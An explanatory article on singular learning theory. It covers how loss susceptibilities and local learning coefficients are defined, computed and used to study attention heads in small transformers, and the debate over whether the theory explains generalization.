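# Loss Susceptibilities in Singular Learning Theory and What They Reveal About Neural Networks

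## Training loss, posterior distributions and why neural networks are singular

A loss susceptibility is a measurement that estimates how a trained neural network, or one part of it, would respond if some of its training data counted slightly more. In a language model, that data can be as little as one piece of a word at one place in one document. The question is whether the response would reveal how the network works.

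The approach comes from physics. A physicist cannot inspect every atom in a magnet, so she applies a weak magnetic field and records how the magnetization shifts. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks. They shift the training data slightly instead of applying a field, and infer the network's internal structure from the pattern of responses. The reasoning is that if one part of a network does most of the bracket closing, extra weight on closing brackets should affect that part more than the others. This hypothesis is plausible, but no theorem guarantees it, so it needs testing.

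### Tokens, contexts and losses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (5,000 of them in the small model that Baker and colleagues studied). The tokens that come before a given place form the context, x. For each context the model assigns a probability to every token y that could come next. Write p(y | x, w) for that probability, where w stands for all the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The per-token loss is

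ℓ(w) = −log p(y | x, w).

After "The cat sat on the", a model that gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The same formula gives the per-sample loss for other data, such as labelled images.

The population loss L(w) is the average per-token loss over the true distribution of contexts and tokens. That distribution is unknown, so in practice we average over a finite dataset of n examples, which gives the empirical loss L_n(w). A token "counts slightly more" when its loss gets slightly more weight in the average. The primer *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) defines susceptibilities with L, because L changes smoothly as the data distribution changes, and estimates them with L_n.

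The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. For the loss 3a² + b², with two weights a and b, the gradient is (6a, 2b), and the Hessian has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves three times as sharply along a as along b. This Hessian has an inverse, with 1/6 and 1/2 on the diagonal. If either 6 or 2 were replaced by zero, the loss would have no curvature in that direction and the Hessian would have no inverse.

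Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of the product of their deviations from their means. Suppose three slightly different settings of the weights give losses of 1, 2 and 3 on one token and 2, 3 and 4 on another. The covariance is 2/3. If the second token's losses were instead 4, 3 and 2, the covariance would be −2/3.

### Attention heads and induction heads

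Baker and colleagues examine attention heads, which are components of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and uses them to mix the information stored at those tokens. The network combines the outputs of all its heads to predict the next token. Many heads learn simple patterns. For instance, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that heads that put much of their attention on the immediately preceding token are common in trained transformers.

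An induction head continues repeated sequences. Suppose a story mentions "Tarn Velloso", with each name a single token, and "Tarn" appears again a page later. At the second "Tarn", the head attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the probability of "Velloso". It can find that token because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already stored, at each position, which token came just before. Heads that work together this way form an induction circuit.

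Baker and colleagues define the corresponding pattern in the data as a repeated pair of tokens uv, where v follows u at most 5% of the time in general. The cut-off excludes common pairs, which a model can predict from frequency alone.

### A cloud of weights around the trained network

Training ends at one setting of the weights, w*. To compute a susceptibility one works instead with a probability distribution over weights, the posterior:

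p(w) = exp(−t L(w)) π(w) / Z.

π is the prior, which expresses any preference among weights before the data come in, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The number t = nβ is the dataset size n times an "inverse temperature" β that the researcher chooses, and it sets how strongly the posterior penalises loss. If two settings of the weights have equal prior probability and their losses differ by 0.01, the one with lower loss is 2.7 times as probable as the other at t = 100 and about 22,000 times as probable at t = 1,000.

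If we replace L with L_n and set β = 1, this is the Bayesian posterior, because exp(−n L_n(w)) is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the n examples. It has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with loss in place of energy.

The full posterior covers every network that fits the data, including many with no connection to the one on the researcher's desk, and sampling from it is computationally infeasible. Baker and colleagues therefore choose a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights. This gives the localized posterior:

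p(w) ∝ exp(−t L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The second term pulls the weights back towards w*, with strength γ. In a direction where the loss rises as (k/2) times the squared distance from w*, the localized posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(tk + γ). A steeper loss means a larger k and so a narrower curve. If the loss is flat, k is zero and only the pull keeps the weights near w*.

Each token has a single fixed loss at w*, so we can't tell from these losses which tokens depend on the same parts of the network. We can learn more from a distribution over nearby weights, because the losses change as the weights vary. If the losses on two tokens consistently rise and fall together, the network probably handles the two tokens in a related way. If a token's loss rises whenever a change to one head makes the network worse overall, that head probably helps to predict the token. The distribution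 also lets us estimate the effect of giving a token extra emphasis without retraining. The extra emphasis would shift the distribution towards weights that predict the token better, and the covariances under the original distribution determine the size of that shift to first order.

However, the answer concerns an idealization. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes Bayesian learning as a model of gradient-based training, with a gap between the two that has to be checked by experiment. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between a susceptibility, which is an expectation under a localized posterior, and what a network does when training actually continues. The opening question can therefore be answered precisely only if it is changed to one about how an average over nearby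 good weights would shift.

It is also necessary to check that the sampled weights stay within the intended neighbourhood. When *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied a standard sampling method to every component of a network, the weights moved well outside it. The paper therefore treats those results as responses to larger, finite disturbances.

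### Regular and singular models

Much of classical statistics assumes that a model is regular. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the susceptibility papers, explains that in a regular model, different weights give different predictions, and even an infinitesimal change in the weights changes the predictions. The Fisher information matrix tests the second condition by measuring how sensitive the model's probabilities are to tiny changes in the weights. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular at weights w if this matrix is positive-definite there (no direction has zero sensitivity), and singular at w otherwise.

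Linear regression is usually a regular model. Its population loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and as data accumulate, the posterior shrinks to a narrow Gaussian around that minimum.

A network with two weights is enough to break this. Let f(x) = a b x, so that the input is multiplied first by b and then by a, and let the correct output be 0 for every input, plus random noise of variance 1. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the loss is the usual one for Gaussian noise, half the squared error plus a constant, then the population loss exceeds its minimum by

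K(a, b) = ½ a² b².

This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the zero-error weights form a cross made up of the two axes. The settings (0, 2), (0, −7) and (5, 0) all compute the same function. The network f(x) = c x has only one weight but can represent exactly the same functions. Its excess loss is ½ c², which has a single minimum at c = 0 and a second derivative of 1, so this network is regular. Since both networks can represent the same functions, singularity is a property of how the weights encode them.

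The Hessian of K is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 2ab |
| **b** | 2ab | a² |

A two-by-two matrix has an inverse only if its determinant is not zero. Here the determinant is a²b² − 4a²b² = −3a²b², which is zero everywhere on the cross. At the point (0, 2) the diagonal entries are 4 and 0, so the loss rises as 2a² when a moves and does not change when b moves. At the origin, where the two arms meet, every entry is zero. Yet the loss is not flat around the origin. Changing a or b alone leaves it unchanged, but changing both by 0.1 raises it by 0.00005. The second derivatives do not show this, because the first nonzero term in the loss's Taylor expansion at the origin is of fourth order. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, describes the same situation when he speaks of settings where one can move in either of two ways but not in both at once.

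Any method that needs the inverse Hessian, such as the classical influence function, therefore fails at the minima of this network. The localized posterior still works there because its covariances are all finite. Around (0, 2), with t = 1,000 and γ = 100, its standard deviation is about 0.016 in a and about 0.1 in b. Elliott and Murfet give this contrast as their main technical reason for restating ideas about curvature in terms of averages and covariances.

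Sometimes the problem is only a redundancy that a better choice of coordinates would remove. If the correct output were x instead of 0, the zero-error weights would satisfy ab = 1, and one could double a and halve b without changing the output. These weights would form smooth curves, and the Hessian would again have no inverse, but one could ignore the direction along the curve. Networks with the common ReLU activation have this scaling symmetry for every neuron, and Murfet considers it the boring case. The cross is different because the number of flat directions changes from point to point.

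Elliott and Murfet describe the general case with the splitting lemma. Near a minimum, one can choose coordinates in which the excess loss is a sum of squares in r directions, where r is the rank of the Hessian, plus a remainder in the other directions that contains only cubic and higher terms. At (0, 2) in the example, r is 1, and using ab as the new coordinate makes the remainder zero. At the origin, r is 0 and the remainder is the entire function. The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss is near a point with a single number.

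Large networks are singular for the same kind of reason. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues this for networks with many layers and shows that the Hessian is degenerate at weights that reproduce the true distribution exactly. According to *The Loss Kernel*, networks of virtually any architecture are singular. In practice, training stops only roughly at a minimum, and a network seldom matches the true distribution exactly, so the curvature in a given direction may be tiny without being zero. The Hessian then has an inverse in theory, but the reciprocals of near-zero numbers dominate it.

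### Origins of the theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory of singular models with his students and collaborators over more than two decades. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, studied neural networks whose true parameters form a set with singular points. Watanabe (2000) pointed out that the Gaussian limit of classical statistics fails for layered networks and mixtures of Gaussians because their Fisher information matrices are singular. His book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) collected the results. The Alignment Forum's *Singular Learning Theory* lists this book and a second textbook from 2018 as the canonical references.

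For a long time, few people outside Watanabe's circle worked on the theory. Researchers began applying it to modern deep learning around 2020. In October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced an AI safety organization with singular learning theory as a main research subject. Researchers at Timaeus released the first susceptibility paper, *Structural Inference*, in April 2025, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations the following year (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

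*Patterning* (2026) runs the method in reverse to choose training data that would produce a desired change in a network. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the idea to reward models, which score the answers of language models. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) computes susceptibilities for small programs whose structure is known in advance. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies them to networks trained on physical data instead of language.

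## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) uses volume to measure how fast the loss rises around a minimum, which curvature cannot do at the origin of the two-weight network f(x) = abx. Near a minimum w*, the excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*). The nearby weights with excess loss below a small tolerance ε form a region that shrinks as ε falls. If its volume shrinks slowly, many changes to the weights leave the network almost as good as before, and the minimum is highly degenerate.

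### Two equivalent definitions

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by the rate of this shrinking. If V(ε) is the volume of weights in a small ball around w* with K(w) < ε, then as ε approaches zero

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Watanabe had proved the formula for the whole space of weights, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to a single minimum. His global learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

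For a model with one weight w and K = w², the excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. For K = w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter. In a regular model with d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose d axes are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Increasing the curvature of the loss changes c but not λ.

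Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error. This is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

The second definition uses the posterior. Let the weights near w* have probability proportional to exp(−t K(w)), and let E_t[K] be the average excess loss under this distribution. Then

λ = lim t E_t[K] as t → ∞.

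For K = w², the distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/(2t), so the average excess loss is 1/(2t), and t times that average is 1/2 at every t. For K = w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4t), so the product is 1/4.

We can show that the two definitions agree by using the normalizing constant Z(t), the integral of exp(−tK). Weights with K well above 1/t contribute almost nothing to this integral, so Z(t) shrinks in proportion to V(1/t), which scales as t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1). The average excess loss is minus the derivative of log Z(t). Multiplying it by t gives λ − (m−1)/log t, which tends to λ as t grows.

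### What multiplicity adds

For K = a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the low-loss region is a cross with curved edges, and its area is exactly

V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε).

The square root gives λ = 1/2 and the single logarithm gives m = 2. The factor of ½ in the loss of the network abx only changes c. Measured by λ, the network abx at the origin is as simple as the one-weight network cx, whereas a regular model with two weights would have λ = 1.

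Away from the origin, for example at (0, 2), the loss is roughly a constant times a², so λ is again 1/2 but m is 1. The crossing and the arms therefore have the same LLC but different multiplicities, because there is extra volume where the arms meet. At ε = 0.000001, the logarithmic term accounts for 87% of the area of the cross.

Multiplicity also makes the measurement converge slowly. For a²b² on this square, t times the average excess loss is 0.39 at t = 1,000 and only 0.44 at t = 1,000,000, while the limit is 0.5.

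If K is a product of even powers of weights, the exponents determine λ and its multiplicity m. A weight raised to the power 2k gives 1/(2k) as a candidate for λ. The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of weights that give it. For example, K = w₁²w₂⁴ gives the candidates 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

Most losses are not products, but Watanabe showed that Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities supplies coordinates in which they become products. Take a² + b² and substitute a = u, b = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), and the area element becomes |u| du dv. A factor of u^h in the area element changes the candidate to (h+1)/(2k), which here is 2/2 = 1, the regular value d/2. Since every candidate is a ratio of whole numbers, λ is always rational. Lau and colleagues also prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not change λ or m. Hessian-based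 measures of flatness do change, for example when one doubles a and halves b.

The right coordinates are hard to find for a realistic network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists the cases where the coefficient is known exactly, including networks without activation functions, and notes that general formulas are largely unknown even for three layers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm, but only for models with two parameters.

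### Watanabe's asymptotic formulas

The coefficient matters to statisticians because it governs two quantities in Bayesian learning. The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) π(w) dw,

and it is low when the model and prior together give the data a high probability. Watanabe proved that

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where w₀ is a best possible setting of the weights. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the first two terms become the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard score that penalizes a model for each parameter.

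Lau and colleagues restrict the integral to a ball around w* and obtain the same formula with the local coefficient, which makes it possible to compare regions of weight space. Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 lower per example than another's, but its LLC is 20 higher. If we ignore the smaller terms, the region with the lower LLC holds more of the posterior until n reaches about 20,000, after which the region with the lower loss holds more.

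The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the log-likelihood is analytic in the weights (equal to its own power series), and that the prior is positive at the minimum. It also requires all the best weights to give the same predictions, and it limits how much the log-likelihood ratio can vary relative to its mean. These last two requirements hold if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether the two requirements are reasonable for real data. The local version also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good minimum nearby.

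The other quantity is the generalization loss G_n, the loss on new data when one averages the model's predictions over the posterior. T_n is the corresponding loss on the training data. As *Dead Directions* (2026) sets out, their expected values over possible datasets are

E[G_n] = L(w₀) + λ/n and E[T_n] = L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n,

up to terms smaller than 1/n. The number ν is the singular fluctuation. For large n it is half the sum, over the training examples, of the posterior variance of each example's loss. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) notes that λ and ν both equal d/2 when the model is regular and contains the truth. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, such a model's expected loss would be 0.005 above the optimum on new data and 0.005 below it on the training data.

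These formulas hold at β = 1. At other inverse temperatures, the λ in the generalization formula becomes (λ − ν)/β + ν, according to Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024). The formulas also describe averaged predictions, whereas a trained network has a single setting of the weights. For a single random draw from the posterior, the excess over L(w₀) is (λ + ν)/n.

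*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) interprets the singular fluctuation ν as the curvature of the free energy with respect to temperature, which corresponds to specific heat in physics. So ν, like a susceptibility, is a fluctuation under the posterior that predicts a response.

### Estimating the coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC with

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

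where the average runs over the localized posterior. This is the second definition with the empirical loss in place of the population loss and t = n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. The choice of temperature comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). He proved that at this temperature the posterior average of nL_n matches the two leading terms of the free energy, with a random error that grows only like the square root of log n.

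A direction in which the loss rises as (k/2) times the squared distance adds ½ · tk/(tk + γ) to the estimate, where γ is the strength of the pull towards w*. This is close to ½ if tk is much larger than γ, and zero if the direction is flat. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is therefore half the number of directions in which the loss rises, with gently rising directions counting for less. For the network abx at (0, 2), with t = 1,000 and γ = 100, it is about 0.49. Lau and colleagues conjecture that for suitable γ the pull does not change the coefficient in the limit, but they leave the proof to later work.

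Lau and colleagues drew the weights using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps. They tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no activation function in between. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact learning coefficient for these networks. They generated random networks at six scales, from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters, and ran 54 to 100 experiments at each scale. The estimates followed the exact values closely, even when measured at weights found by training.

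This is good evidence that the estimator can work at large scale, though the conditions were favourable. The networks could represent the true distribution by construction, and the researchers tuned the sampler separately for each scale. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but the estimates came from randomly chosen minima, and Lau and colleagues say they do not know for certain that the local coefficients there equal the global one.

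No exact LLC value is available for a realistic network, so one can only compare estimates with each other. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it did not distinguish those runs.

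### Refined coefficients and attention heads

A single LLC for a whole network doesn't distinguish between its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) narrows the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC fixes all the weights outside one component, such as an attention head, and measures volume only over that component's weights. The data-refined LLC uses the same network but measures the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code. The two refinements can be combined.

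Researchers tracked the 16 attention heads of a two-layer transformer through 50,000 training steps. The curves of the heads' weight-refined local learning coefficients looked alike early in training, then separated. A standard clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their types: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorize common token sequences, or "multigrams". In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorized more multigrams, while those with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching.

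The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, finished training with nearly identical weight-refined LLCs. When the LLC was measured on code, 1:6 had a clearly higher value, which suggested that it had specialized further. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing each head's output with its average and seeing which predictions worsened most. These involved punctuation and special characters more often for 1:6 than for 1:7. The curves on code also implied that 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6, and a separate measure of how well the model used earlier context supported this.

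The refined coefficients also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. They measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. From the middle of training, the first-layer multigram heads lost much of their information about such text, although they still mainly handled multigrams. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had begun to support the second layer. To test this, they altered only the signal from the first-layer heads to head 1:5, which matches brackets. Late in training, this harmed predictions of nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

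The checks did not rely on the LLC, so these findings add evidence beyond the estimates. But they come from 16 heads in a small network, and most of the measurements took place during training, when the weights are unlikely to be at a minimum. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates but not their exact values. They also say they could not have confidently grouped the heads from the final values alone.

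In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the coefficient in larger models, the Pythia family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed each model, for instance by storing its weights with fewer bits, until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher LLC estimates tolerated less compression, and when the compression used fewer bits, the relation was linear over a large part of training. This supports ranking models by their estimates, but it can't show that any single estimate is correct.

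*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a competing measure, based on local volume, that needs only a few samples and works far from a minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the LLC to grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing training data to generalizing. Susceptibilities developed the idea of refinement in another direction by measuring how a component responds to a small change in the data, down to one token.

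### Does the theory explain generalization?

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data, yet training tends to find one that works. Some introductions to singular learning theory suggested that this happens because the posterior favours weights with a low λ, which have fewer effective parameters and so compute simpler functions, and simpler functions generalize better.

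In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that a low λ does not imply a simple function. λ depends on how a model encodes functions in its weights, and one can design a model that favors complicated functions. His example is a degree-four polynomial in which each coefficient is a product of its own weights, and some coefficients have more weights than others. He argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), this model would favor x⁴ over the constant 1.

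The example does not quite work as stated. If there are enough data to fix the whole polynomial, each of its five coefficients adds ½ to λ, however many weights it multiplies and whether or not it is zero. Every polynomial in the model then has λ = 5/2, and only the multiplicities differ. Skalse's general point is right, though, and Lau and colleagues give a cleaner example in their response to him. Their model has one weight between 0 and 1:

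f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The excess loss grows like w¹⁶ near w = 0, so the lookup table has λ = 1/16, while the simple function at w = 1 has λ = 1/2. Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures complexity relative to a model and need not match the complexity of the task. They suspect that the two are related in neural networks, but they have no proof.

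Skalse also objects to the theory's use of the infinite-data limit, because classical learning theory already guarantees good generalization there, and the puzzle is how networks generalize from limited data. A more common complaint is that Bayesian learning differs from gradient descent. Skalse does not share it, because he considers the two similar in practice. Murfet, who defended the theory in the comments, thinks the difference is larger than Skalse does.

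Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, when the BIC would penalize it heavily. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, because λ can be far below d/2, although doubts remain about the infinite-data limit, gradient descent and the variance assumptions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He conceded that the theory is far from answering this. It does, however, reduce the question to why L(w₀), λ and ν are small for such networks, and Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial.

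Another commenter tried to connect λ directly with simplicity. If a network of width three generated the data and we fit one of width four, the spare neuron gives the best weights extra freedom, so λ is lower than it would be if the data required all four neurons. Skalse replied that this assumes small networks describe the world well. He believes that a low λ goes with simplicity in real networks, but he treats this as an additional assumption, not a consequence of Watanabe's theorems.

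Skalse's argument is stronger on this question, and Murfet largely accepted the criticism. Murfet now sees the theory's value in studying phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training, but the published summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk still presents it as an explanation of why neural networks generalize.

The objection about finite data matters more for that programme. A later post on singular learning theory (SLT), *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that in networks with very many weights the errors in Watanabe's approximation could be enormous at realistic dataset sizes. Murfet thinks the accuracy of the formulas should be tested by experiment, and reports that they have worked well in small models with fairly little data. This problem affects susceptibilities less, because a susceptibility is a covariance at a chosen, finite t and is defined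 whether or not the asymptotic formulas are accurate there.

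## How a loss susceptibility is defined and computed by hand

A susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of an observable changes as we make a chosen small change to the training data. An observable is any function φ(w) of the weights, such as the loss on another token or a loss tied to one component of the network. The simplest choice is the population loss L.

### From shifted data to a covariance

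Let q be the true distribution of contexts and next tokens, and let q′ be any other distribution, for instance one that contains only computer code. Mixing a fraction h of q′ into q gives

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′.

At h = 0.01, one token in a hundred comes from q′. A population loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions:

L^h(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

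and L′ is the average loss under q′. The shifted data have their own posterior,

p_h(w) = exp(−t L^h(w)) π(w) / Z(h).

Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ under this posterior. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility of φ to the shift as

χ = (1/t) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0.

For small h, the average therefore moves by about h t χ. If q′ consists of one of the n training examples, doubling that example's weight corresponds to an h of about 1/n. Since t = nβ, the average then moves by about βχ.

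The definition seems to call for a new posterior for every q′, but we can compute the derivative from the original posterior alone. The average is a ratio of two integrals, ⟨φ⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h), with

N(h) = ∫ φ exp(−tL − thΔL) π dw and Z(h) = ∫ exp(−tL − thΔL) π dw.

Differentiating either integral with respect to h multiplies its integrand by −tΔL. If brackets without a subscript stand for averages under the original posterior, then at h = 0

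N = Z⟨φ⟩, N′ = −tZ⟨φ ΔL⟩ and Z′ = −tZ⟨ΔL⟩.

The quotient rule gives

d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = N′/Z − NZ′/Z² = −t (⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by t leaves

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

Physicists call this kind of identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. The random fluctuations of an undisturbed system determine how it would respond to a small disturbance. The minus sign appears because more emphasis on q′ makes the weights that do badly on q′ less probable, so if φ tends to be high at those weights, its average falls.

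The identity holds exactly for any t and any prior, in both singular and regular models. Baker and colleagues assume that the weights lie in a bounded region and that the model gives every token a positive probability, which keeps the integrals finite.

The susceptibility is proportional to the difference q′ − q. Moving the data half as far toward q′ gives half the response, and moving it the same distance away from q′ gives the same response with the opposite sign. A large susceptibility may therefore mean only that q′ is very different from q, so Baker and colleagues warn against comparing magnitudes between shifts. For example, a network may respond more to mathematics problems than to web pages only because the mathematics problems differ more from its training text.

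### One token in one context

The narrowest possible shift puts all of q′ on one token y in one context x. L′ is then the per-token loss ℓ_xy, and the identity becomes

χ_xy = −Cov[φ, ℓ_xy − L].

This is the per-token susceptibility. Gordon, Murfet and colleagues, in *Towards Spectroscopy*, describe it as the measured response to upweighting y in context x.

L appears in the formula because the probabilities must still add up to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of all the others. Suppose a token is a random digit whose loss stays at 2.3 for all nearby network weights. Because its loss is constant, it has zero covariance with any observable, but χ_xy still equals Cov[φ, L], which is positive if the observable φ is L. With more random digits in the data, a smaller share is text that the network can predict, so the posterior spreads out and the average of L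 rises.

A token's susceptibility does not depend on the level of its loss, because adding a constant to ℓ_xy does not change the covariance. Two tokens with losses of 0.1 and 6 at the trained weights have the same susceptibility if every nearby change in the weights changes both losses by the same amount.

Per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the data. Covariance is linear, so we can take the average over q inside it:

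E_q[χ_xy] = −Cov[φ, E_q[ℓ_xy] − L] = −Cov[φ, L − L] = 0.

Shifting weight from the rest of the data to the token therefore lowers the observable's average if the value is negative and raises it if the value is positive.

Averaging over q′ instead of q gives

E_q′[χ_xy] = −Cov[φ, L′ − L] = χ,

which is the susceptibility to the whole shift towards q′. Once we know the per-token values, we can find the response to any new mixture of the same tokens by taking a weighted average, with no further sampling.

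Baker and colleagues checked this property on their small language model. For each attention head and each of several text collections, they estimated the susceptibility to a shift in which a tenth of the data came from the collection. They also estimated per-token susceptibilities for tokens from the collection and averaged them. These averages should be ten times as large as the first estimates, because a per-token susceptibility refers to a full shift. The line of best fit had a slope of 9.794, and the correlation was 0.958. Since the averaging property is a theorem, the scatter around the line comes from errors in the estimates. The check supports the estimates, but it can't show whether susceptibilities reveal anything about how the network works.

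### Two patterns and one weight

A model with a single weight is simple enough to work out completely. Suppose the data consist of two equally common patterns, A and B, with losses

ℓ_A = (3/2) w² and ℓ_B = (1/2) w².

The population loss is the average of the losses on the two patterns, so L = w². Both losses are lowest at w = 0, but the loss on A rises three times as steeply as the loss on the other pattern.

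Let t = 10 and let the prior be flat. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−10w²), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/(2 × 10) = 0.05. If the observable is L itself, its posterior average is the average of w², which is 0.05.

We also need the variance of w². For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, the average of w⁴ is 3v², so the variance of w² is 3v² − v² = 2v². Here v² is 0.0025, so the variance of w² is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005.

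Extra weight on A gives ΔL = ℓ_A − L = w²/2, and so

χ_A = −Cov[w², w²/2] = −½ × 0.005 = −0.0025.

For B, the difference ℓ_B − L is −w²/2, and χ_B = +0.0025. The two values average to zero, as they should. For a q′ that is three-quarters A and one-quarter B, the weighted average of the two values is −0.00125. The covariance formula gives the same number, since ΔL is then w²/4.

We can confirm χ_A by differentiating directly. With a fraction h of extra A, the loss is

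L^h = (1 − h) w² + h (3/2) w² = (1 + h/2) w².

The posterior is still a bell curve, but its variance is now 0.05/(1 + h/2), which is also the new average of L. The derivative of that average at h = 0 is −0.025. Dividing by t = 10 gives −0.0025 again.

The sign depends on whether a pattern narrows or widens the posterior. A penalizes departures from w = 0 more than the average pattern does, so adding more of A narrows the posterior and lowers the average of L. Adding more of B widens the posterior.

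The size of the susceptibility depends on how the posterior is set up. In this example χ_A = −1/(4t²), so raising t from 10 to 100 makes it a hundred times smaller. Adding a pull of strength γ towards w = 0 changes the variance to 1/(2t + γ). With t = 10 and γ = 20, the variance halves and the susceptibility shrinks to a quarter, from −0.0025 to −0.000625. Susceptibilities are therefore comparable only if they come from the same t and γ.

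The observable must also stay fixed while the data shift. If we tracked L^h instead of L, its average would be 0.05 at every h and the derivative would be zero. This average times t is the model's LLC of 1/2. Baker and colleagues describe a susceptibility whose observable is a loss as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but their derivation of this link lets the observable shift with the data. In the two-pattern model, the LLC does not change, although the susceptibilities are not zero.

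The example also bears on a claim by Elliott and Murfet. For regular models with L as the observable, they expand the covariance in powers of 1/t and find that its leading part has two terms. One compares the curvature of the token's loss with the curvature of L. With a single weight it is

(1/(2t²)) × (ℓ″/L″ − 1),

which for A is (3/2 − 1)/200 = 0.0025, the covariance found above. The other term involves the third derivatives of L. Elliott and Murfet dismiss the curvature term as uninformative about structure because it averages to zero over the data. They conclude that the patterns seen in real networks are direct evidence of nonzero third derivatives. The two-pattern model is a counterexample to that inference. Its third derivatives are all zero, yet its susceptibilities separate A from B. The term with third derivatives also averages to zero over the data, so averaging to zero can't be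 what makes a term uninformative.

### A magnet with a wall inside

A model with one weight has no internal structure to find. To show how covariances can reveal structure, Elliott and Murfet use the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. It is a square grid with a spin of +1 or −1 at each site. The energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree, and a configuration of spins has probability proportional to exp(−β × energy). The inverse temperature β plays the same role here as t does for a network.

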